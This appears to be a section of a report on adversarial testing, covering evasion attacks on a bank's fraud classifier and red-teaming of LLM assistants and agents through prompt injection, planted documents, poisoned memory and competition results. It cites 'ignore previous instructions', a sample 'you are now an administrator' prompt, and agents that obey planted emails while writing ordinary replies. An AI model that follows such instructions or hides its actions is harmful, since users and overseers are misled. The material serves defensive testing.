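If an attack changes three features by 0.3, 0 and −0.4, the L0 norm is 2, the L2 norm is 0.5 and the L-infinity norm is 0.4. An L-infinity limit allows small changes everywhere, such as a faint pattern over a whole photograph, while an L0 limit allows large changes in a few places, such as a sticker on a road sign. The features need a common scale first, because otherwise a change of 1 could mean one dollar in one column and one year in another. Developers often rescale each feature so that a change of 1 equals one standard deviation.

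### The fast gradient sign step

Under an L-infinity limit, the best attack on a linear classifier takes one line of algebra. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to derive the fast gradient sign method. Suppose the classifier calculates a score from the features x₁ to xₙ and flags the payment if the score is above zero:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

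The attacker may raise or lower each feature by at most ε. Changing feature i by ηᵢ changes the score by wᵢηᵢ. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker lowers every feature that has a positive weight and raises every feature that has a negative one, each by the full ε. Feature i then takes ε|wᵢ| off the score, and the total reduction is:

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The payment reaches the boundary when this reduction equals the original score, so the smallest successful ε is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

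If a classifier has the weights 0.5, −1.0 and 0.25 and gives a payment a score of 0.3, the attacker needs an ε of 0.3 / 1.75, or about 0.17, because the absolute weights add up to 1.75. Lowering the first and third features by ε and raising the second by ε brings the score to zero, and any larger change in the same direction makes the payment pass. An attacker who could change only one feature would do best to raise the second, which has the largest absolute weight, and would have to raise it by 0.3.

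The required change shrinks as the number of features grows. With 300 features whose weights had the same average size, an ε of about 0.0017 would be enough. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain how changes too small to see can fool an image classifier, since the tiny effects add up across an image's thousands of pixels.

For a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient instead of the weights. The gradient measures how much a tiny change in each feature would affect the model's error, and the attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction that increases the error. The step is exact for a linear model but approximate for a neural network, whose gradient changes as the input moves. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by up to a quarter of its range raised the error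 rate to 99%, although people could still read the digits. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

Random changes of the same size do much less harm, because their effects on the score tend to cancel out. If the bank tested its classifier only by adding random noise to payments, it would learn little about how well the classifier would withstand an attacker.

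### Stronger searches and attacks without the model's weights

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step goes outside the perturbation limit, PGD projects the input back to the nearest point within the limit. With an L-infinity limit of 0.17, for example, it reduces a change of 0.20 in a feature to 0.17. PGD has no advantage over a single step on the three-feature classifier, because the gradient is the same everywhere, but on a neural network it often finds attacks that a single step misses.

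Many fraud detectors have no useful gradient. XGBoost, for example, adds up the results of many decision trees, which branch on conditions such as whether a transaction amount exceeds $500. Raising the amount from $430 to $431 would normally leave the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on financial models, therefore does not count gradient attacks on XGBoost as valid tests. A report that a tree model "resisted" PGD, a gradient attack, probably means the tester chose the wrong attack.

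Other attacks use only the model's outputs, so they work on trees as well as neural networks. HopSkipJump needs only the decision to hold or allow a payment. It starts from an allowed payment and moves it towards the fraudulent one until it reaches the boundary between the two decisions. It then makes small random changes around that point and uses the resulting decisions to estimate which way the boundary faces. It takes a step based on this estimate, moves towards the fraudulent payment again, and repeats the process to find an allowed payment as close as possible to the fraudulent one.

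Square Attack also needs the model's score. It changes a random group of features and keeps the change if the score moves in the right direction. Otherwise, it tries another change. In an image, the group is a square patch of pixels.

Both attacks can take thousands of queries for a single input. On their own computer, testers only have to wait, though HopSkipJump was so slow that Zeng and colleagues ran it on only part of their benchmark. A thief might have to make a real payment for every query, and the bank would probably notice long before the search ended.

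A thief can avoid most of those queries by attacking a substitute, a model trained for the same task. Attacks that work on the substitute sometimes work on the target too. When Goodfellow and colleagues created altered digits with one neural network and tried them on another, the second network misclassified 40.9% of them. Attacks made directly on that network had succeeded 89.4% of the time, so transferred attacks were less effective but still a serious threat. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) found few studies of attacks on fraud detectors, but describes one in which researchers designed their attacks against a substitute they called the Oracle.

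### A step-by-step evasion test

OWASP puts these searches in order, starting with the one that gives the tester the most information. The bank's testers could apply its procedure as follows.

1. **Decide which inputs are feasible.** The testers list the payment details a thief could control, the values each could take, and the checks that would reject a strange payment before it reached the classifier.
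2. **Search with full knowledge.** They use the model's internals to look for feasible payments that evade it. OWASP lets testers skip this step if an attacker is very unlikely to obtain the model.
3. **Search with answers only.** They run HopSkipJump or Square Attack, allowing no more queries than the attacker in the threat model could make.
4. **Try a substitute.** They train one on data that the attacker could plausibly get, attack it with PGD if it has gradients, and send the successful payments to the real classifier.
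5. **Judge the harm.** They work out what the evasions would cost the bank. If any feasible input would do unacceptable harm, the system fails the test.

Testers can stop as soon as one search finds an input that is both feasible and seriously harmful, but otherwise they continue testing. OWASP gives the example of a private model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. A search that uses only the model's answers finds only harmless or infeasible errors. The tester then trains a substitute model on a public collection of horse photographs and attacks it with PGD. Several of the resulting images also fool the private model, one with unacceptable consequences, so the system fails the test.

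The bank's classifier is private too, but the full-knowledge search is probably worth running. The bank already has the model, the search is usually faster than one that uses only the model's answers, and an insider might leak the model file. If the classifier is a tree model, the testers can replace PGD with a search that uses the branching conditions directly.

OWASP also recommends trying changes based on domain knowledge after the automated searches. For fraud, it makes sense to try these first, because the bank's investigators already know that thieves split large transfers into small ones, and a search that alters one payment at a time would not discover this tactic.

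The procedure also tests the defences around the model, including whether the bank can detect or limit a long series of trial payments. In their final judgement, the testers need to consider how often a trick works and how much money is involved, because getting one $5 payment through may not matter, but a trick that works every time for $5,000 clearly does. After any repair, they should confirm that honest customers' payments still go through.

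### Why feasibility matters more for payments than for images

Almost any combination of pixel values is a valid image, and a small norm is a reasonable sign that a person would not notice the change. Feasibility still matters for images, since an attacker who can only put an object in front of a low-resolution camera cannot control individual pixels. For payments, though, a norm can be wrong in both directions, because a tiny change may be impossible, such as making a customer's account slightly older, while a large one may be easy, such as sending $1,000 instead of $10,000.

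In the three-feature example, suppose the features are, in order, the amount, the age of the customer's account and the number of payments in the past hour. The original attack relied mostly on raising the account's age, which a thief cannot do. Without that feature, the remaining absolute weights add up to 0.75, so the smallest ε rises from 0.17 to 0.3 / 0.75 = 0.4.

Even this attack may be impossible, because the number of payments has to be a whole number. If one standard deviation is two payments, lowering the feature by 0.4 would mean making 0.8 fewer payments. The thief could make one fewer, which lowers the score by 0.125. If one standard deviation of the amount is $200, cutting the transfer by $70 lowers the score by the remaining 0.175. The thief therefore needs to wait until one earlier payment no longer counts and then reduce the transfer by slightly more than $70, which is quite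 practical.

Categories cause a similar problem. Developers often split payment type into several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. An attack that changes every column by 0.17 might produce a payment that is 83% card purchase and 17% bank transfer. Some fields also depend on each other. In loan data, the monthly instalment has to match the amount, interest rate and length of the loan.

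Zeng and colleagues showed that a model can seem safer than it is if testers run an ordinary attack and discard impossible records afterwards. They attacked a neural network that predicts loan defaults, using a version of PGD with a limit of 0.1. After they discarded the records that broke the rules, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. They then repeated the test with the same limit but built the rules into the search, which corrected invalid values as it ran and left alone any field that a borrower could not change. This found an average of 2,832.3 successful attacks.

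The first search had wasted nearly all its effort on impossible records, so its low count showed little about the model's resistance. On a dataset of online payments, correcting invalid values also increased the number of feasible attacks, but protecting the fields that attackers could not change reduced that number again. Testers should therefore report separately whether a record is valid and whether the attacker could have produced it. How the researchers handled the rules could also change which type of model looked most resistant, so a bank comparing two classifiers has to use the same rules for both.

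Attack tools can build in such rules in different ways. According to *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), one version of PGD turns each rule into a penalty that grows as a record breaks it, while a search method called MOEVA treats obeying the rules and keeping the change small as separate goals. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that includes HopSkipJump-style answers-only attacks and can run attacks with or without the rules. AURORA rounds values where necessary, allows only one category per field, and gives less weight to attacks that stray too far from the original record. An attack that exceeds the distance threshold by half counts for 55% of a full success.

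This weighting may help compare models, but a finding needs a yes-or-no answer about whether somebody could make the payment. AURORA's definition of an invalid record also covers only badly formed categories, so the bank would have to add its own rules about account ages and payment histories.

Accuracy can also be misleading when fraud is rare. In one of FraudBench's card datasets, only 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, so a classifier that approves everything is 99.83% accurate. The clearest attack success rate (ASR) for the bank would be the share of fraudulent payments that the classifier normally catches but misses after a feasible change.

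### The main testing tools

Four open-source tools appear often in guides to testing classical models: the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), Foolbox, TextAttack and Microsoft's Counterfit. OWASP reviews all of them except Counterfit, but the OWASP review relies on popularity figures from 2024, and parts of it are out of date. The table gives the most recent evidence of maintenance found in package indexes and repository trackers.

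| Tool | Attacks | Data | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Evasion, extraction, inference and poisoning | Images, tables, text, audio and video | Version 1.20.1 released in July 2025; code updated in December 2025 |
| Foolbox | Evasion | Images | Latest release over two years old in June 2026 |
| TextAttack | Evasion | Text | Version 0.3.11 released in August 2026 |
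| Counterfit | Evasion, extraction and inference | Images, tables and text | Last recorded code update in October 2023 |

ART is the best fit for the fraud classifier. LF AI & Data's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20* lists support for neural networks, XGBoost and other common tree libraries. ART is also the only one of the four that covers poisoning. Trusted-AI's *Releases* records that version 1.17 added a membership inference attack that needs only the model's answers, not the true labels. The latest version listed in pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* dates from July 2025. Testers should run ART on an isolated machine because releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* reports a critical flaw that can let a malicious model file run code.

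*Foolbox* looks for the smallest change that fools a model, which its developers consider the most comparable measure of robustness. This suits research on image classifiers better than fraud testing, where the smallest change may be impossible to make in practice. Ecosyste.ms counted no commits to Foolbox in the year to June 2026, although the project had nearly 3,000 stars on GitHub, so popularity is a poor guide to whether a tool is still maintained. The attack algorithms remain valid, but old code may stop working with new versions of the libraries it needs.

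TextAttack (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tests models that classify or translate text. It builds each attack from four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a way of changing the text and a search method. One attack might replace words with synonyms until a complaint classifier labels an angry letter as praise. The constraints are meant to preserve the letter's meaning, but they often fail. The developers studied two leading synonym attacks and found that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors and that many altered the meaning. With stricter constraints, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points, so most of the apparent weakness came from inputs that should not have counted, as with loan records.

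Microsoft built Counterfit as a command-line layer over other tools, including ART and TextAttack. It includes a sample credit-fraud model and shows how to attack the model with HopSkipJump in a few lines of code. The demonstration is useful, but the bank would be better off using ART directly because Counterfit's last recorded update was in 2023.

None of these tools has built-in rules for which fields a thief can change, so testers have to supply them. Silva and colleagues add that most such tools focus on generating attacks and leave users to choose the measures and compare the results.

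### What carries over to language models

Attacks on language models can also be grouped by whether they require full knowledge of the model, require only its answers, or transfer from another model. GCG uses a model's weights, PAIR and TAP use its replies, and an attacker can develop prompts on one model and try them on another. Dreadnode's *Release Notes* (2026) describe attacks that need a model's weights and are run on a local open-weight substitute. Transfer has similar limits for language models. In Mehrotra and colleagues' test, most of the prompts that worked on GPT-4 Turbo failed on Claude 3 Opus.

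Evasion tests apply directly to some parts of the bank's assistant. A filter that labels messages as safe or malicious is a classifier, even if it protects a language model. OWASP points out that rewording a prompt injection to get past a detector is essentially an evasion attack. The bank can therefore test such a filter with TextAttack, as long as it checks that the reworded injections still work on the assistant.

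Norms are much less useful for language models. Text consists of separate words or word fragments, so an attacker cannot change a word by a small numerical amount. The attacker can use a gradient to help choose which word to replace, but still has to try whole replacements. A jailbreak also has no original input that it must resemble, so it can be a page of fiction or a string of nonsense, as long as it gets the forbidden reply.

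For a chatbot, the feasibility of an attack depends on the attacker's access. A customer can type almost anything into the chat window, but an outsider who wants to plant an instruction has to get a letter into the document store. Judging whether an attack succeeded is also harder than with a classical model, because a chatbot's reply seldom has a known right answer to check against.

### Can one framework test both?

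Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) say in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that their framework removes the need for separate libraries for classical and generative models. This is plausible for the basic loop, since both kinds of test propose an input, send it to the target, score the answer and use the result to choose the next input, although they carry out these steps very differently.

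| Part of the test | Fraud classifier | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A row of numbers and categories | Messages, documents and tool outputs |
| Typical change | Lower the amount by $70 | Rephrase a request or plant a letter |
| Success | The classifier allows a fraudulent payment | The assistant gives a harmful reply or emails the wrong person |
| Feasibility | The thief could make this payment | The attacker could put this text where the assistant reads it |
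| Search method | HopSkipJump or Square Attack | TAP or Crescendo |

Counterfit offers one set of commands for testing models that use images, tables or text, but each attack works only with certain types of data. For example, HopSkipJump can attack the sample credit-fraud model but not the sample model that classifies film reviews.

A common framework could save the bank work on connecting to targets, storing results and rerunning tests after a change. The testers would still have to write separate feasibility rules and success criteria for the classifier and the assistant. They should also report the two success rates separately, because an average of blocked payments and refused requests would not describe the safety of either system.

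## How are retrieval systems and agents tested as whole systems?

The bank's customers reach the language model through an application that adds documents and instructions to their messages, filters the replies and can send email. The filter may stop a jailbreak that works on the model alone. But an outsider can get text to the model through the document store without logging in, and the model can leak customer data if it misuses the email tool. Testers therefore have to attack the assistant in the form that customers will use.

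The documents a system retrieves can also affect its answers to ordinary questions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, tested seven AI services before the US midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. The services cited web pages, so some of the outdated information may have come from those pages and not from the models. Testing a model without retrieval would miss these errors.

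The surrounding application can matter as much as the model. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes 21 simulated applications, all tested with the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, and 50 attacks each. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven applications and less than 20% in nine, including three where none succeeded. The attackers' goals also differed between applications, so the spread doesn't come only from the software around the model. Still, the owner of any one application would have learned very little from a single success rate for gpt-oss-20b.

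### A procedure for prompt injection

OWASP sets out how to test a complete application for prompt injection. The testers collect known attacks from public repositories or from a tool such as garak, and check that the collection covers the main techniques. They leave out attacks whose success the bank would accept, such as getting the assistant to write a silly poem, but save them in case the bank changes its mind.

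They then tailor the rest to the application. For example, they might ask for another customer's balance, or tell the assistant to email it to a stranger, rather than use a stock request for malware. Attacks also need to be tailored to the model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted older injection attacks much better than its predecessor. When red teamers wrote new attacks for the upgraded model, the success rate rose sharply.

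Each attack needs its own detection, which is a check for whether the attack worked. In one of OWASP's examples, the attacker asks for a person's phone number and the check looks for any string of digits in the reply. This would also flag a bank's own helpline number, so the testers would do better to give an invented customer a unique number and search for that. In another example, a support ticket contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to fetch a database password and include it in the answer. The check looks for a call to the password tool followed by any action that sends data outside.

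Attacks should enter the system the same way real data does. Testers should send chat messages through the application and its filters, and upload a planted letter as a customer would. Pasting the letter's text straight into the model's input would skip the file conversion, the filters and the search, any of which might remove the attack. Testers also reword or encode attacks that a filter blocks. They run every test several times, with the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as in production.

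After the run, the testers judge how much harm each successful attack could do and how likely an attacker is to try it. OWASP tells them to assume that attackers know every attack in the collection. Attacks through the chat window are likely because anyone can type into it. The likelihood of a planted letter depends on whether an outsider can get one into the store unnoticed. An alert may make a risk acceptable if staff would respond in time, but not if they would read it the next morning, after an email has already been sent. OWASP also warns against dismissing a severe outcome because it seldom appeared in the tests.

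The testers also check that legitimate requests still work. They should include harmless letters that contain instructions, such as a request to send a form to a new address, because a filter can easily mistake these for attacks. They should test every language that customers use. In the election study, the AI services failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish and 14% of the same questions in English.

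### Testing the document store

To find the passages most relevant to a question, a retrieval system usually converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then picks the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's.

The testers can check without the model whether this search can return passages that a customer has no right to see. They create two invented customers, upload a letter for each, and query the index with one customer's credentials. If the other customer's letter comes back, the system fails, even if the assistant would have declined to quote it. OWASP treats this as a failure because the data has already left the area that should have contained it. A test through the chat window could easily miss this fault, because the model might refuse nine times and quote the letter on the tenth.

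To test for indirect injection, the testers upload a letter with a planted instruction and confirm that the search returns it before they look at the model's response. Otherwise, they could not tell whether the model resisted the instruction or never received it. For example, the file converter might have dropped the hidden text, or the system might have split the instruction between two passages. The testers should also plant letters that poorly match the likely questions, since search systems sometimes return unexpected passages.

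*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) counted how many attacks got through each stage of such a system. In a public contest, participants tried to write emails that would make a simulated assistant send an unauthorized message. They knew which defences they faced and could keep trying. The table gives the results of the main phase.

| Stage reached | Emails |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 |
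| Retrieved and passed to the model | 362,000 |
| Not flagged by a detector | 180,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 |
| Message had the right address | 6,100 |
| Message also had the right content | 3,000 |

Only about 0.8% of the emails succeeded. Retrieval looks easier here than it normally would be, because in two of the four levels the system always included the attacker's email. Another 21,400 emails would have produced exactly the message the attacker wanted if a detector had not flagged them. Counting those as successes would raise the rate to about 6.6%, and it could have been higher if participants had not had to write around the detectors. Of the flagged emails, 19% triggered the email tool, compared with 4% of the others. Wording clear enough to steer the model is probably also easier to detect.

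A planted document can do harm without containing an instruction. A letter that states a false overdraft fee could change other customers' answers, so the testers should compare the assistant's answers before and after adding one. They can also forge a letter's source or date, for example by labelling it "bank policy", to see whether the assistant relies on it more. OWASP recommends deleting a document and checking that its index entries and any temporary copies are gone too. If an attacker could steal the stored embeddings, the testers should try to reconstruct the original text from them.

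### The four layers of an agent

The bank's assistant is also an agent because it can send email. OWASP divides the penetration test of an agent into four layers: the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure, and communication between agents. Before attacking any layer, testers check that each control works in normal use, so that they don't mistake a control that never worked for one that an attack defeated.

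At the reasoning layer, the attacker tries to change what the model decides to do. The testers send injections through every source of text the model reads, including its tools' output. They test single messages and long conversations separately. They also test what happens when a tool returns an error or the conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, since the bank's instructions may lose their effect.

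Testers can check tool execution without the model by calling the email tool directly and trying to send one customer's data to another customer's address. If the tool sends the message, the only protection is the bank's written instruction to the model, which a successful injection can override.

The infrastructure layer includes the servers, passwords, access keys and logs. The testers look for credentials that a hijacked agent could read, and they check whether it could change or delete the record of its own actions. If it could, the bank might never learn about an attack.

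The bank's assistant works alone, so it has no messages between agents to test. If the bank later added a second agent that could refund disputed payments at the assistant's request, the testers would forge a request from the assistant, alter a genuine one in transit, and try to pass an instruction from a planted letter through the assistant to the refund agent. If that last attack worked, an attacker could get money from the bank by fooling the assistant, even though the assistant can't issue refunds itself.

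People who approve an agent's actions can also be fooled. OWASP suggests testing whether an urgent tone, confusing details or a long run of routine requests gets staff to approve something they would normally reject.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) arranges its tests by threat instead of by layer. The alliance, an industry group, wrote it with OWASP's AI Exchange project. Its 12 categories include attacks on an agent's goals, memory, permissions and supply chain. In one permission test, the bank's testers could give the assistant a supervisor's access for a single task, withdraw it, and then ask for a record that only supervisors may open. If the assistant kept notes between conversations, the testers could also test its memory. They could try to plant a false note that a customer had already proved their identity, then start a new conversation and see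 whether the assistant skipped the identity check.

### Why the reply is poor evidence

An agent can do something harmful and then write a normal reply. In an example from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant obeys, and the user sees an ordinary summary. A judge that read only the reply would miss the attack. Such a judge could also report a harmful action that never happened, because a model may write that it has sent an email when it never called the tool.

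The Gray Swan competition that produced this example used code to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also checked whether the reply hid the attack, and an attempt had to pass both checks to count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its official attack success rate was 8.5% because only about half of those attempts also passed the check on the reply. The higher figure is more useful for the bank, because an email to the wrong person leaks data whether or not the assistant's reply mentions it.

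The testers can record the contents of a test mailbox and the invented customers' accounts, run the attack, and compare the contents afterwards, much as AgentDojo does in its simulated bank. They then restore everything to its original state so that one attack can't affect the next. They should also save the log of tool calls so that the bank knows about blocked attempts as well as leaks. If the assistant tried to send the data and the email tool blocked it, no data leaked, but the model still obeyed the attacker.

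### What PyRIT could test on agents

Many tools for attacking language models check only the model's text output. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance published an evaluation of PyRIT against the threats in its guide. PyRIT did well at sending attacks, holding long conversations and logging the results, but it had no built-in way to observe what an agent did.

| Threat | What PyRIT could test | What testers had to add |
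|---|---|---|
| Gaining a higher role | Whether the model accepts a false claim about its permissions | Prompts and scoring for the application |
| Changing the agent's goal | Whether a conversation can gradually shift it | Prompts and scoring for the application |
| Poisoned memory | Whether the model accepts a false memory stated in the chat | A connection to the agent's real memory |
| Misuse of tools | What the model writes about using a tool | A record of actual tool calls |
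| Gradual change over long tasks | Long conversations, without measuring the change | Their own analysis of the logs |
| Changes in the agent's internal state | Nothing directly | A connection to the agent's own software |
| Attacks that involve several agents | Nothing directly | Code to coordinate several targets |

The roles and memories in these tests existed only as claims in a prompt. In one sample prompt, the tester tells the model that it is now an administrator and asks for a system command. If the model complies, the tester learns that it is easy to persuade, but the agent's real access controls might still block the command. The model can also write a refusal after the agent has already called the tool.

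The evaluation includes a test plan with two sets of 20 prompts and refusal rates of 90% and 95%. These rates are probably illustrations, not measurements, because they appear under a heading about the expected output and the plan lists running the tests as a next step. The evaluation also uses older names for PyRIT's components, which suggests that the alliance tested an earlier version. Some of the limits it describes, such as the small choice of systems that PyRIT could connect to, may no longer apply.

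The bank could fill the most important gap with a short program that checks the test mailbox after each attack and reports whether an email went to the wrong address. PyRIT would write and send the attacks, and it could use the program's result as its score. The attacker model would then adjust its attacks based on what the assistant did as well as what it wrote.

### Results from large competitions

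Public competitions test agents against many people who make repeated attempts. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 participants in a Gray Swan competition made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports more than 62,000 successes, with at least one against every model. Measured by user session, indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Only about 3% of individual attempts succeeded. The results give the bank a good reason to spend more time on planted letters than on the chat window.

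In Gray Swan's later competition, which checked whether replies hid the attack, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still found at least one successful attack on Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They had an advantage over a normal outsider because they could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, but the planted text could not change in response to what the agent did. The lower rates compared with 2025 do not show that agents became safer, because the scenarios, models and definition of success had all changed.

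The organisers replayed successful attacks against other models. The 44 that had beaten Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Opus. If the bank's testers can obtain successful attacks from elsewhere, they should start with those that beat the most resistant models. One template, based on the pretence that the agent was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such contests are especially useful for models that already resist known attacks, because people keep inventing new ones.

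The Gray Swan competitions mainly compared models, while Abdelnabi and colleagues also compared the defences around a model. The table shows how many teams eventually got past the defences in the level where they had to steal a figure from another email and the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text | 53% |
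| TaskTracker, which looks for changes in a model's internal activity after it reads the email | 44% |
| Language model asked to spot injections | 32% |
| All of them together | 17% |

Across all levels, successful teams averaged 89 failed submissions before beating the text classifier and 506 before beating the language model. In a second phase with stronger defences, nobody beat the full combination of defences when it protected GPT-4o-mini. Several defences changed at once in that phase, so it is unclear which change helped most.

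Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the contest on newer models. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, failed 32% of the time, although its ASR on earlier benchmarks was below 5%. Many of the contest emails read like ordinary office messages. One successful email was written as if from a colleague in trouble with the boss, who offered pizza and beer in return for sending a confirmation. A filter that looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would not flag it.

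Competitions are also testing systems that are closer to finished products. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, a three-week Gray Swan contest in late 2026 offers prizes for indirect injections that work on production agent harnesses, the software that connects a deployed agent's model to its tools.

### Where ordinary penetration testing takes over

Much of the assistant is conventional software, and prompts are a poor way to test it. The program that reads uploaded PDFs may have a flaw that lets a crafted file run code on the server. The search service may accept requests from people who have not logged in. If the bank connects its tools through MCP, the server behind them may be open to SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. The alliance points out that PyRIT doesn't test for network intrusion or ways to bypass a login. The bank therefore needs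 penetration testers to look for these flaws.

A useful rule is to ask whether an attack would still work with the model switched off. If it would, a penetration tester can probably find it faster and reproduce it more reliably. Under this rule, penetration testers could also take on the direct queries to the document index and the direct calls to the email tool, but the AI testers would have to tell them which customer may see which document.

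OWASP recommends combining the two kinds of testing, because a flaw can look minor until someone finds a way to reach it. Suppose the penetration testers discover that the email tool runs any command hidden in a subject line. They rate the flaw low risk because only the assistant can call the tool. The AI testers then find that a planted letter can make the assistant copy a subject line word for word. Together, the two flaws let an outsider who can get a letter into the document store run commands on the bank's server.

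## How far can a reported attack success rate be trusted?

A penetration tester's claim is fairly easy to check, because a command either runs on the bank's server or it doesn't. An attack success rate (ASR) is harder to check. Suppose a scanner sends n attacks to the bank's assistant, and the judge gives each reply a verdict v, which is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The ASR is the average of the verdicts:

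ASR = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The assistant's behaviour affects the attack success rate (ASR) only through the judge's verdicts. If the bank uses a different judge, the ASR can change even when every attack and reply stays the same.

### Rules, model judges and people

A rule looks for particular text in a reply. It takes almost no computing power, always gives the same verdict on the same reply, and lets a tester see why it gave that verdict. Rules work well when success leaves an exact trace, such as a test customer's account number, but they often fail when the meaning depends on context. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, and so classed a reply as a refusal even though the model had said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another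 rule missed a jailbreak because the model adopted the attacker's requested persona but left out the colon after the persona's name.

A language model acting as judge can take the whole reply into account, but it can misapply its instructions. In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, the attacker asked for two answers, one that refused and one that complied. The judge identified harmful advice in the second answer but passed the reply because the first was a refusal. In another example, Giskard used a language model to write the safety requirements for a target, and the model invented a rule that the assistant must offer users a way to report problems. The judge then failed a good refusal to help with hacking because it didn't include a way to report problems.

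Researchers usually measure other judges against human labels, but people are slow and don't always agree. The labellers hired for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had to pass a short quiz, and the researchers who reviewed 90 of their assignments found 95% agreement on whether a reply was harmful. Labellers also need a definition of "harmful", and these, like HarmBench, counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions would not have worked.

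### The 2024 comparison of four scanners

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval against Command R, LLaMA 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o, using about 5,000 prompts in total. They labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand to estimate a margin of error for each tool's judge. All the software dates from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current versions. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the four models.

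| Tool and type of attack | Prompts | Reported ASR | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks | 802 | 39–73% | 10.7–17.2% |
| garak, gradient-based | 41 | 36–51% | 0.05–0.2% |
| garak, context and continuation | 2,852 | 11–25% | 13.2–26.4% |
| garak, harmful code | 252 | 46–82% | 14.5–18.3% |
| PyRIT, jailbreaks | 310 | 7–30% | 0.01–15.8% |
| PyRIT, multi-turn | 20 | 9–45% | 0.1–22.7% |
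| Giskard, jailbreaks | 90 | 8–57% | 3.1–12.6% |
| Giskard, context and continuation | 100 | 16–40% | 0.2–15.6% |
| CyberSecEval, harmful or insecure code | 757 | 10–20% | 18.1–19.8% |
| CyberSecEval, jailbreaks | 251 | 45–51% | 10.7–14.3% |

The same model could look weak or strong depending on the tool. garak's jailbreaks succeeded against Command R 73% of the time, and PyRIT's 8% of the time. Both the attacks and the judges differed, so we can't tell from these two numbers how easy Command R was to jailbreak. Some margins of error were larger than the rates. CyberSecEval reported a 10% success rate for its code attacks on Command R, with a margin of error of 19.3 percentage points, so the true rate could have been close to zero or nearly 30%.

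One of garak's judges had the largest margin, 26.4%, which Brokman and colleagues equate with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. Error rates in normal use are probably higher, because the researchers left out replies with ambiguous outcomes.

Two rows are based on very few prompts. If 9 of 20 attacks succeed, the attack success rate (ASR) is 45%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 66%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies. The interval accounts for chance variation from sampling, but not for mistakes by the judge.

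The very small margins in the table also look wrong. Brokman and colleagues labelled 60 prompts for garak's gradient-based attacks and 45 conversations for PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, so a single mistake would be an error of about 2%. A margin of 0.1% is hard to explain unless some of the values are fractions with a percent sign added, so that 0.1% means 10%. This affects the study's conclusion that PyRIT's judges were the most reliable. PyRIT's simple average margin is smaller than Giskard's if the small values are correct, but larger if they are misprints.

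### What happens when only the judge changes

In *When Scanners Lie*, another Fujitsu team compared two judges on the same attacks and replies. The researchers ran 25 of garak's attack categories against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, three times each, and collected about 23,000 replies. One judge was garak's default detector for the category, usually a rule, and the other was the language model Grok 4.1 with general instructions about what counts as a successful attack.

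The researchers measured disagreement reply by reply. Let d be 1 if the two judges give a reply different verdicts and 0 if they give it the same one. The disagreement rate is the average:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

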